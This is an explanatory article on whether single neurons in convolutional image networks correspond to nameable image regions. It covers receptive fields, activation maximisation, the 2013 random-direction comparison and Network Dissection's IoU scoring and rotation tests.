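# Can individual neurons be attributed to specific image regions? The evidence for and against, and the role of the standard basis

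## What it means to tie a neuron to a part of an image

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes a picture through a series of layers to compute an output, such as the label "dog". Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A neuron, or unit, is one component of a layer's output, and its value for a given picture is its activation. Most layers preserve the layout of the picture, so a researcher can draw a neuron's activations over the image as a highlighted region. The region often falls on something with a name, such as a dog's head, a lamp or a wheel. Since 2013 researchers have disputed how much this shows about the neuron. Some hold that many neurons respond to one identifiable thing each, while others hold that networks store what they have learned in patterns spread over many neurons, in which case the region for a single neuron shows a mixture of things.

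### Channels and positions

The simplest kind of neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

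A convolutional layer applies small windows of weights, called filters, across the whole image, and each filter keeps the same weights at every position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) introduced AlexNet, which has 96 filters in its first layer. Each filter has 363 weights, covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and moves four pixels at a time. It produces one number at each position, giving a 55 by 55 grid of 3,025 numbers. This grid is the filter's activation map, and the filter's output over all positions is called a channel. Later convolutional layers apply their filters to activation maps instead of pixels. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 by 13 cells.

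The word "neuron" can mean a whole channel or a channel at one position. Conv5 has 256 neurons if each channel counts as one, and 43,264 if each position in each channel counts separately. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate parts of a network, uses "neuron" only for a single position and "channel" for the whole channel. Feucht and Bau mention the disagreement and add that the work they discuss mostly uses "neuron" for the whole channel.

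For image regions, it matters a good deal whether "neuron" means a channel at one position or a whole channel. A channel at one position depends on a patch of the image that the architecture fixes before training, whatever the picture shows. The dispute is about whole channels, which cover the entire image and have no patch of their own. A channel's highlighted region moves from picture to picture, and only experiments can establish whether it keeps landing on the same sort of thing.

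### How large a patch affects one position

The receptive field of a channel at one position is the part of the image that can affect its value there. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for networks in which the data follow a single path. The size is one pixel plus, for each layer, one less than the filter's width, multiplied by the product of the step sizes (strides) of all earlier layers. The strides matter because they space cells further apart in the image. Neighbouring cells in AlexNet's first map are four pixels apart, so making a filter applied to that map one cell wider makes the receptive field four pixels wider. Pooling layers, which in AlexNet keep only the largest value in each small window of a map, count in the same way.

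| AlexNet layer | Window width | Stride | Calculation | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 | 163 |

AlexNet's input is 227 pixels wide, so a receptive field 163 pixels wide covers about half the image's area. The field fits entirely inside the image at only the central 25 of the 169 positions. At the others, part of it extends past the edge.

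A pixel inside the receptive field may have almost no influence on the neuron. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel affects the neuron through every path of weights that connects them, and pixels in the centre have far more paths than pixels at the edge. With three layers of three-pixel-wide filters along a single line of the image, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the neuron. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

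As layers are added, the profile of influence approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. With 20 such layers and equal weights, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the region within two standard deviations of the centre is only about 15 pixels wide. Luo and colleagues call the part with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Their derivation starts from networks without activation functions and needs extra assumptions to cover ReLU. In simulations, the width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Luo and colleagues also found that in some networks the effective receptive field starts small and widens during training.

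Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the receptive fields of trained networks with AlexNet's architecture. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in every copy with a random patch 11 pixels wide. They then recorded how much the activation changed. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the receptive field of a conv4 channel was about 60 pixels wide, compared with a calculated width of 131. After the pooling layer that follows conv5, it was 72 ± 20 pixels, compared with a calculated 195. The sizes were almost the same in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted mainly by object. The measurement covers only the images that activated each channel most strongly, but it suggests that a strong response in conv5 usually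 depends on a patch about a third as wide as the image.

In newer networks, the calculated field doesn't show which part of an image a neuron depends on. The 152-layer ResNet, from a much deeper family of image classifiers, has a calculated field 1,451 pixels wide, more than six times the width of a standard input image. According to *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), the effective field in this family stops growing at a certain size.

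The highlighted region in a published picture can be much smaller than the area the neuron depends on. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues enlarge the small activation map to the size of the image, anchoring each value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between them. They then keep only the parts above a threshold that the channel exceeds at 0.5% of positions across the dataset. One cell of AlexNet's conv5 map becomes a spot roughly 16 pixels across, although its value may depend on an area 70 pixels or more across. A tight highlight on a dog's ear could therefore come from a neuron that responds to ears only when there is a head around them.

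### Where, what, and whether the network uses it

An activation map shows where in one picture a neuron responds. Showing what the neuron responds to across pictures takes separate evidence, and so does showing that the network uses the neuron to detect it. People arguing about neurons often infer each of these from the one before.

A neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, shows how the first two can differ. *Feature Visualization* presents an image optimised to activate this neuron, which looks like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When the procedure was set to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly fit this pattern, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. On a photograph of a furry dog's head, the highlighted region could look much the same whether the neuron responds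 to dogs' heads or to fur.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found a similar gap in attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to a network's final output. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map picked out the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. The researchers then split the map by channel and collected the pictures in which each channel had contributed most. For one channel, the relevant parts of these pictures were all red, and the same channel also contributed at a red stripe in the bird's tail. This is some evidence that colour mattered, though "red spot" was the researchers' own reading of the examples, which they describe as subjective.

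A neuron correctly labeled as responding to trees might still not affect anything the network does about trees. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ask whether such a correlation is spurious or reflects a causal role. Achtibat and colleagues found that strong activation does not always mean a neuron is important to the output, so they ranked images by the neuron's contribution. The direct test is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or to its average and measuring what changes. A neuron can fail this test despite having a tidy activation map, or pass it while responding to many unrelated things.

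### Neurons as axes

An alternative to studying single neurons is to study combinations of them, which are easiest to think about geometrically. In a layer with two neurons, the output for any input is a pair of numbers. We can plot this pair as a point, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. This plane is the layer's activation space. Likewise, a layer with 256 neurons has a 256-dimensional activation space. In a convolutional layer, each position of the image gives one point, so a single image gives 169 points in conv5.

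The axes that correspond to single neurons make up the standard basis, which *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls the activation basis. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the case where only one weight is nonzero.

Suppose the layer represents two features, or properties of the input, which are fur and wheels. In one version of the network, fur produces the point (1, 0) and a wheel produces (0, 1). The first neuron's map highlights fur and the second's highlights wheels. In another version, fur produces (0.8, 0.6) and a wheel produces (−0.6, 0.8). The second neuron now activates on both, at 0.6 and 0.8, so its map highlights both. The layer has lost no information, however. Adding 0.8 times the first neuron's activation to 0.6 times the second's gives 1 for fur and 0 for a wheel, so a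 map drawn for the direction (0.8, 0.6) highlights fur alone.

A neuron can therefore be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, even when there are no more features than neurons. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes this point in a glossary, quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

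The two versions of the layer differ by a rotation, a change of axes that keeps all distances between points. In matrix form a rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Let W₁ hold the weights leading into the two neurons and W₂ the weights leading out of them, with no activation function in between. For an input x the output is W₂W₁x. Replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, and the rotation cancels:

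(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂(RᵀR)W₁ = W₂W₁

If the outgoing weights in the first version are 3 and 1, the output is 3 for fur and 1 for a wheel. In the rotated version, the outgoing weights become 1.8 and 2.6. Fur then gives 1.8 × 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.6 = 3, and a wheel gives 1.8 × (−0.6) + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1. The two networks give the same output for every input, but only in the first does each neuron respond to just one of the two features. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses this two-layer network as the simple case for asking whether a layer has a privileged basis, meaning axes that the architecture or the training procedure treats differently from other directions.

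In a purely linear network, one can transform a hidden layer by any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation, because inserting M⁻¹M between two layers has no effect (*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, 2026). Training does not necessarily favour the directions of individual neurons either. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which rotating the hidden layers at the start rotates the entire course of training. So if the random starting weights favour no direction, the trained weights will not systematically favour one.

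The cancellation also works in large models, wherever the layers communicate through linear maps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested it on a language model whose layers read from and write to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. They had adjusted the model's normalisation so that it also did not depend on the choice of axes. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it. The model's test loss, about 3.02 before the rotations, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

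Image networks contain nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, so their weights cannot be rotated freely like this. One can still rotate a layer's finished output and have the next stage first undo the rotation. As Bau and colleagues point out in *Network Dissection*, the network then classifies exactly as before, although every new axis is a mixture of the old neurons. Accuracy therefore cannot show which axes are meaningful.

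That leaves two possibilities. The first is that features align with individual neurons, which *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) says is also called "local coding" or "grandmother neurons". The paper says introductory texts often present this as how networks work, but it considers the matter unsettled. If this view is right, the maps of single neurons should match nameable things, and rotating the axes should spoil the match. The second possibility is that features align with other directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) says the mathematics gives no immediately obvious reason for a feature to align with a neuron, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds that even a privileged basis does not guarantee it. In that case, the maps of many neurons should be mixtures, and some weighted combinations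 of neurons should give cleaner maps than single neurons do. A more radical version of this view is that most directions correspond to interpretable concepts, so a random combination would do as well as a neuron.

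## 2009 to 2015: the first neuron pictures, and the finding that random directions look as meaningful

Researchers have two basic ways to find out what a neuron responds to. They can run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, or they can start from random pixels and adjust them until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. Either way, a person has to interpret the pictures. In 2013, researchers applied the first method to random combinations of neurons and found that the pictures looked as coherent as those for single neurons.

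### Finding images and making them

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, considered both methods. They saw two problems with collecting top images. A researcher has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. The neuron may also depend on only part of each image, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. So they searched over all possible inputs instead, a technique they called activation maximisation. If h(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, the aim is to find

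x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Argmax means the input that gives the highest value, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. Fixing this length at ρ prevents the search from raising the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. For a neuron in the first layer, this input is a scaled copy of the neuron's weights. For higher layers, a program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and rescales the image. It repeats these steps until the activation stops rising.

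Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network, trained without labels on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images per neuron, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's activation is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it mostly activated the neuron it was made for and not the others. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were simple.

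Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used both methods on a much larger network, with a billion connections, that learned from 10 million unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. They also measured how accurately each neuron could separate 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other images, using the best of 20 activation thresholds. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, and the best neuron before training scored 67.0%. When the researchers removed training images in which a face detector had found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. They took the neuron's 48 top images and its optimised image as confirmation that it had learned to respond to faces.

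These results show that training produced a neuron that was fairly good at telling faces from other things, but not that it was better than other directions in its layer. Le and colleagues did not test combinations of neurons. Their main comparison outside the network was with simple filters applied directly to the pixels, the best of which scored 74.0%.

Activation maximisation was harder to use on convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. The search tended to find extreme pixel values and fine repeated patterns that activated the neuron but didn't look like anything recognisable. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) addressed this by shrinking the pixel values after each step, blurring the image, and setting to zero any pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. They looked at the results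 of 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable pictures. The pictures were much clearer than before, but they depended partly on what the researchers found recognisable.

Top images avoid this problem because they are real photographs. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) treated single neurons in the pooling layer after AlexNet's conv5 as object detectors. They ranked about 10 million image regions by each neuron's activation, discarded overlapping ones and displayed the top 16. Of the six neurons in the main text, one responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs, and one to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the layer has a few neurons tuned to particular classes and a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material.

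In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to find which part of a top image matters. They traced each of a channel's nine strongest activations back to the pixels by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the network's operations approximately in reverse. Pooling discards the location of the largest value in each window, so they recorded these locations on the forward pass and used them on the way back. The top images for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the tracing highlighted the grass in the background.

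### Random directions in place of neurons

All this work assumed that single neurons were the right things to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x, and let I be a set of images that the network has not trained on. The usual method looks for images that come closest to

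x′ = argmax over x in I of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, so the inner product is simply the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v:

x′ = argmax over x in I of ⟨φ(x), v⟩

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an image gives activations of 2, 0.5 and 1. The image's score is 2 for the first neuron and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 for the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0). Ranking every image by each score gives one set of top images for the neuron and another for the direction. The network and the images stay the same, so any difference between the two sets must come from the choice of direction.

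The first experiment used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues showed a row of top test images for each of four neurons and four random directions, and captioned each row with what its images had in common. They described one neuron as sensitive to a round stroke in the lower part of the digit, and another as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. They described the random directions in similar terms, such as "lower left loop". They then repeated the comparison on AlexNet with photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Again, the images within each row seemed to belong together for both neurons and random directions.

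Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. In their view, the meaning in a network's high layers lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. This cast doubt on the idea that networks separate the properties of an image onto different neurons. They compared their result to earlier work on word vectors, where directions capture relations between words but individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

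The evidence for this conclusion was thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, without a score, how coherent each row of images was, and they didn't count how many neurons or directions gave coherent rows. If 90% of neurons and 50% of random directions did, a few examples of each could easily look equally good. Digits also make coherence easy to find, since any ten images that are mostly 2s will share some stroke. The descriptions containing "or", which appear for both neurons and random directions, are even easier to satisfy. A comparison with an untrained network, like the one Le and colleagues used, would have helped to show how much coherence to expect without training.

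It is also unclear how far the result applies to image regions. Szegedy and colleagues framed their question around the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected. Each neuron there depends on the whole image and has no activation map. They did not specify which layer the AlexNet pictures came from. If they came from that layer, the experiment didn't directly test channels like those in conv5, whose highlighted regions are at issue here.

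### Covering the image a patch at a time

One way to find the region a neuron depends on is to cover different parts of an image and see when the neuron's activation changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs. At each position, they recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the activation dropped when the square covered the dog's face, the same region their tracing method had picked out. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to some text on the car, but covering a wheel affected the classification most. The region that produces the strongest response in a layer therefore may not be the one that matters most for the output.

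Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test systematically, using random patches to measure receptive fields. They chose each channel's top images from a set of 200,000 and moved the patch three pixels at a time. They then centred each image's map of activation changes on the point of strongest activation and averaged the maps. The table gives the average width of the resulting regions, in pixels, for the networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet.

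| Layer | Calculated width | Measured, trained on scenes | Measured, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The measured width is almost the same as the calculated width in the first pooling layer, but little more than a third of it in the last. A patch of that size can hold an object or part of one, so it made sense to ask people what the patches showed.

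The scene network was trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, with no labels for the objects in them. Zhou and colleagues first checked whether its answers depended on objects. They removed labelled objects from a picture one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version the network classified correctly still contained the bed in 87% of bedrooms, the window in only 21% of bedrooms, and a bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

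Then they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name what each channel responded to. The workers saw the 60 images that activated a channel most strongly, with the responding region marked. They described the common theme in their own words, flagged the images that didn't fit it, and placed the theme in one of six categories, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit. In each layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Among these channels, colours and simple elements were more common in early layers, and objects and scenes in later ones.

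Of the 256 channels in the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine people and six lamps. Each of the six lamp channels responded to a particular type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the other 115 channels might represent textures or parts, or reflect incomplete learning. In the network trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, 15 channels detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs.

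The objects with the most detectors tended to be the most useful for recognising scenes. The number of channels per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of labelled scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for identifying a scene. This is good evidence that the workers weren't simply reading objects into the pictures, but weaker evidence about neurons in particular, because random directions might well pick out the same objects if the layer as a whole represents useful objects. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask workers to name any random directions.

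They did go beyond the top images in one respect. They compared the channels' highlighted regions with labelled objects in the SUN database, which has 8,220 fully labelled scene photographs, and reported that many channels located their objects very well. They read the finding by Szegedy and colleagues as a sign that networks trained on ImageNet represent each object with a distributed code. They thought scenes were a clearer test case because a scene has obvious parts, the objects in it. An object can then have its own detector even though many neurons together represent the scene.

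Yosinski and colleagues came to a similar view of a network trained on ImageNet, using a program that displayed every channel's activation map live as someone moved objects in front of a webcam. They described the representations in some layers as "surprisingly local", with detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in conv4 and conv5. One conv5 channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. They also found channels that didn't correspond to any natural part, and they considered it an open question whether features belong to single channels or are spread across several.

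### How both results can be true

Random directions can give coherent top images even if every neuron responds to exactly one thing. Suppose a layer has four such neurons, for dogs, wheels, text and grass, and the random direction is (0.7, 0.5, −0.1, 0.5). A photograph of a dog on grass that activates the dog and grass neurons at 10 each scores 7 + 5 = 12. A wheel on grass at the same strength scores 10, and a dog indoors scores 7. If the collection has plenty of dogs on grass, they will fill the top images, and a person will say the direction represents dogs outdoors.

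The theme breaks down lower in the ranking. A wheel at 10 with a little grass at 4 also scores 7, the same as the dog indoors. The top row doesn't show this mixture because it contains only the images in which several of the direction's components are high at once. In a real layer, with hundreds of neurons, a random direction has many weights of similar size, so the theme would probably be looser. Still, images that strongly activate the same set of neurons are likely to resemble each other in some way. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their analysis covers only a particular subset of inputs and doesn't explain what the layer does with the rest.

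Top images can make a neuron look more selective than it is, because they show only its strongest responses. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 channel whose nine top images all featured dog faces. When they showed the network a photograph of a cat on a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers. Its optimised images hinted at this, but none of the top nine contained a flower. Those nine were fewer than one in 140,000 of the about 1.3 million training images. The workers hired by Zhou and colleagues saw 60 images for each channel, but these were also the ones with the strongest responses. A theme that fits all 60 shows what drives a channel hardest, but the channel could still respond more weakly to something else. Later comparisons of neurons with learned directions also examined these weaker activations.

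The two studies' findings are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a neuron is special, since a random direction can produce one too. Zhou and colleagues matched more than half the channels in one layer to objects, but had no comparable figure for random directions. Testing whether neurons are more meaningful than random directions would require scoring both in the same way, in the same layer.

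*Feature Visualization* reports an impression, formed by working with these pictures, that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. This is consistent with both earlier results, but the paper also gives no count, and its pictures of random directions were hand-picked for being interpretable. Bau, Zhou and colleagues published a scored comparison the same year.

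## 2017: Network Dissection scores neurons against labelled regions

Researchers needed an automatic score to compare neurons fairly with random directions, and Bau and colleagues provided one with a method called Network Dissection. It measures how well the region a neuron highlights matches outlines of objects, parts and materials that people had drawn on photographs for other purposes. It can score any direction in a layer's activation space in the same way.

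### From activation map to score

Bau and colleagues first merged several collections of labelled images into one, which they named Broden, for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It has more than 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts, each of which is a scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The average colour label appears in almost every image, but the average object label appears in 491 images and the average scene label in only 38.

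For each neuron k, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the neuron's activation map, Aₖ(x).
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. The marked pixels form a mask, Mₖ(x).
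5. Compare the mask with L꜀(x), the set of pixels that have the label for concept c.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled region, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. Both sums cover every image in the dataset except those with no labels of the same category as c. Without this exception, highlighting a dog in an image where nobody had labelled objects would lower a neuron's score. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

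Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron doesn't score higher just because its activations are generally large. All neurons highlight about the same total area, and the score depends on where that area falls.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04. If a neuron passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its neurons detect. Six neurons that all detect lamps add one to this count.

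### How lenient 0.04 is

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of 10,000 pixels each, and dogs cover 20,000 of the million pixels. A neuron's mask covers 5,000 of the million (0.5%). The score depends on how many of these 5,000 pixels fall on dogs.

| Case | Highlighted pixels on dogs | Highlighted pixels elsewhere | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask placed at random | 100 | 4,900 | 24,900 | 0.004 |
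| Just above the bar | 1,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 0.042 |
| Every highlighted pixel on a dog | 5,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.25 |

The neuron in the middle row counts as a dog detector, although 80% of the area it highlights is something else and it misses 95% of the dog pixels. That standard is lenient, but the neuron's mask falls on dogs ten times as often as a random mask would, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

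The last row shows that low scores are partly a result of the method. The mask is only a quarter of the size of the dogs, so even a neuron that highlights only dogs can't score above 0.25. The maximum is lower for concepts that cover more of the dataset. If black covered 20% of all pixels, a neuron that highlighted only black pixels would score at most about 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, and wouldn't count as a detector.

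Real scores are well below 1. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show 30 selected neurons from three networks trained on scenes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. For comparison, in a later version of the method they used a separate network to label images. That network had an average IoU of only 0.234 on objects, although its developers had trained it specifically to outline things.

A neuron with a low IoU can also carry a lot of information about its concept. In that later version, from 2020, Bau and colleagues highlighted the top 1% of positions for each neuron instead of the top 0.5%, but kept the IoU threshold at 0.04. One neuron in VGG-16, a 16-layer network that they tested on scenes, matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. A cut-off on this neuron's highest activation in each ImageNet picture separated the two airplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of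 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

The threshold is still in use. The 2025 paper *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* applies it to 512 directions learned from an 18-layer ResNet, and 407 of them count as interpretable, covering 269 concepts.

### Checking the labels against people's

Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the automatic labels, using AlexNet trained on the same 205 kinds of scene as in the 2014 study of object detectors. Workers in that study had already written descriptions of the network's neurons. New workers judged which of these descriptions fitted, and Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as interpretable if it had an accepted description. In conv5, 194 of the 256 neurons were interpretable.

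For each interpretable neuron, workers then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, and the workers did not know which was which.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable neurons | Human labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
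|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best in conv5, where many neurons respond to objects and parts. They did worst in conv1, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that neurons respond to there. The 71% for conv5 covers only the 194 interpretable neurons, so it overstates how often the method finds a good label for a random neuron in the layer.

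Some of the disagreements are hard to settle from the images. People described one conv4 neuron as a window detector, while the program labelled it "chequered". Many windows are chequered, so both labels could fit the images that activate the neuron most.

Like all evidence from top images, the check also can't reveal when a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat, so a worker who saw only those three pictures would accept either "pet" or "animal" as the label. But the IoU is 1 for "pet" and only 0.5 for "animal", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo enlarge the union.

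Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring labels on neurons from image and language models. In two of the tests they made the labels less accurate, which should lower a good score. They first gave each neuron's label to extra inputs at random, doubling the number that had it. IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons, but the share of top inputs with the label never fell. They then removed half the labels, and IoU fell for 93.6% of neurons. IoU was one of only five scores to pass both tests. For neurons whose function was known, however, correlation picked out the right labels more reliably than IoU did. The researchers think this is because IoU requires a threshold, which discards information about how strongly the neuron responds.

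Network Dissection's results also varied with training in ways that make sense. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, whose input contains no colour. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors and AlexNet the fewest. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation had far fewer than the standard one.

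### Rotating the neurons

Bau and colleagues used the score to revisit the question from 2013, and set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in activation space match some concept, so a neuron matches one only because it is a direction like any other. The second is that such matches are unusual, and that training aligns concepts with individual neurons. They treated the first as the default because of Szegedy and colleagues' finding.

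Replacing the neurons with random directions should therefore leave the number of detected concepts about the same under the first hypothesis and lower it under the second.

Bau and colleagues generated 256 random directions for conv5 by filling a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then adjusting it so that the new axes had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The result is a random rotation, Q. If f(x) is the list of 256 activations at one position, each number in the rotated list Qf(x) is a weighted sum of all 256 activations. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, positive or negative, and no single neuron dominates.

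Bau and colleagues scored the 256 rotated maps exactly as they had scored the neurons. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors.

Network Dissection also tested smaller rotations, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q). In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 30. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, and Q^α makes each turn by a fraction α of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased.

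The rotation leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the later layers first undo it. If g stands for those layers and g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), then

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The loss of detectors must therefore come from the choice of axes.

A result from one rotation of one network could be due to chance. An extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell substantially in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

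The extended paper also helps explain why random directions had looked so good in 2013. Zhou and colleagues took five concepts and compared the best neuron for each with the best axis of a randomly rotated layer. For most concepts, the neuron had both a higher IoU and more convincing top images. For heads, the rotated axis had highly consistent top images but a lower IoU across the dataset than the neuron's, a difference that can't be seen from the top images alone.

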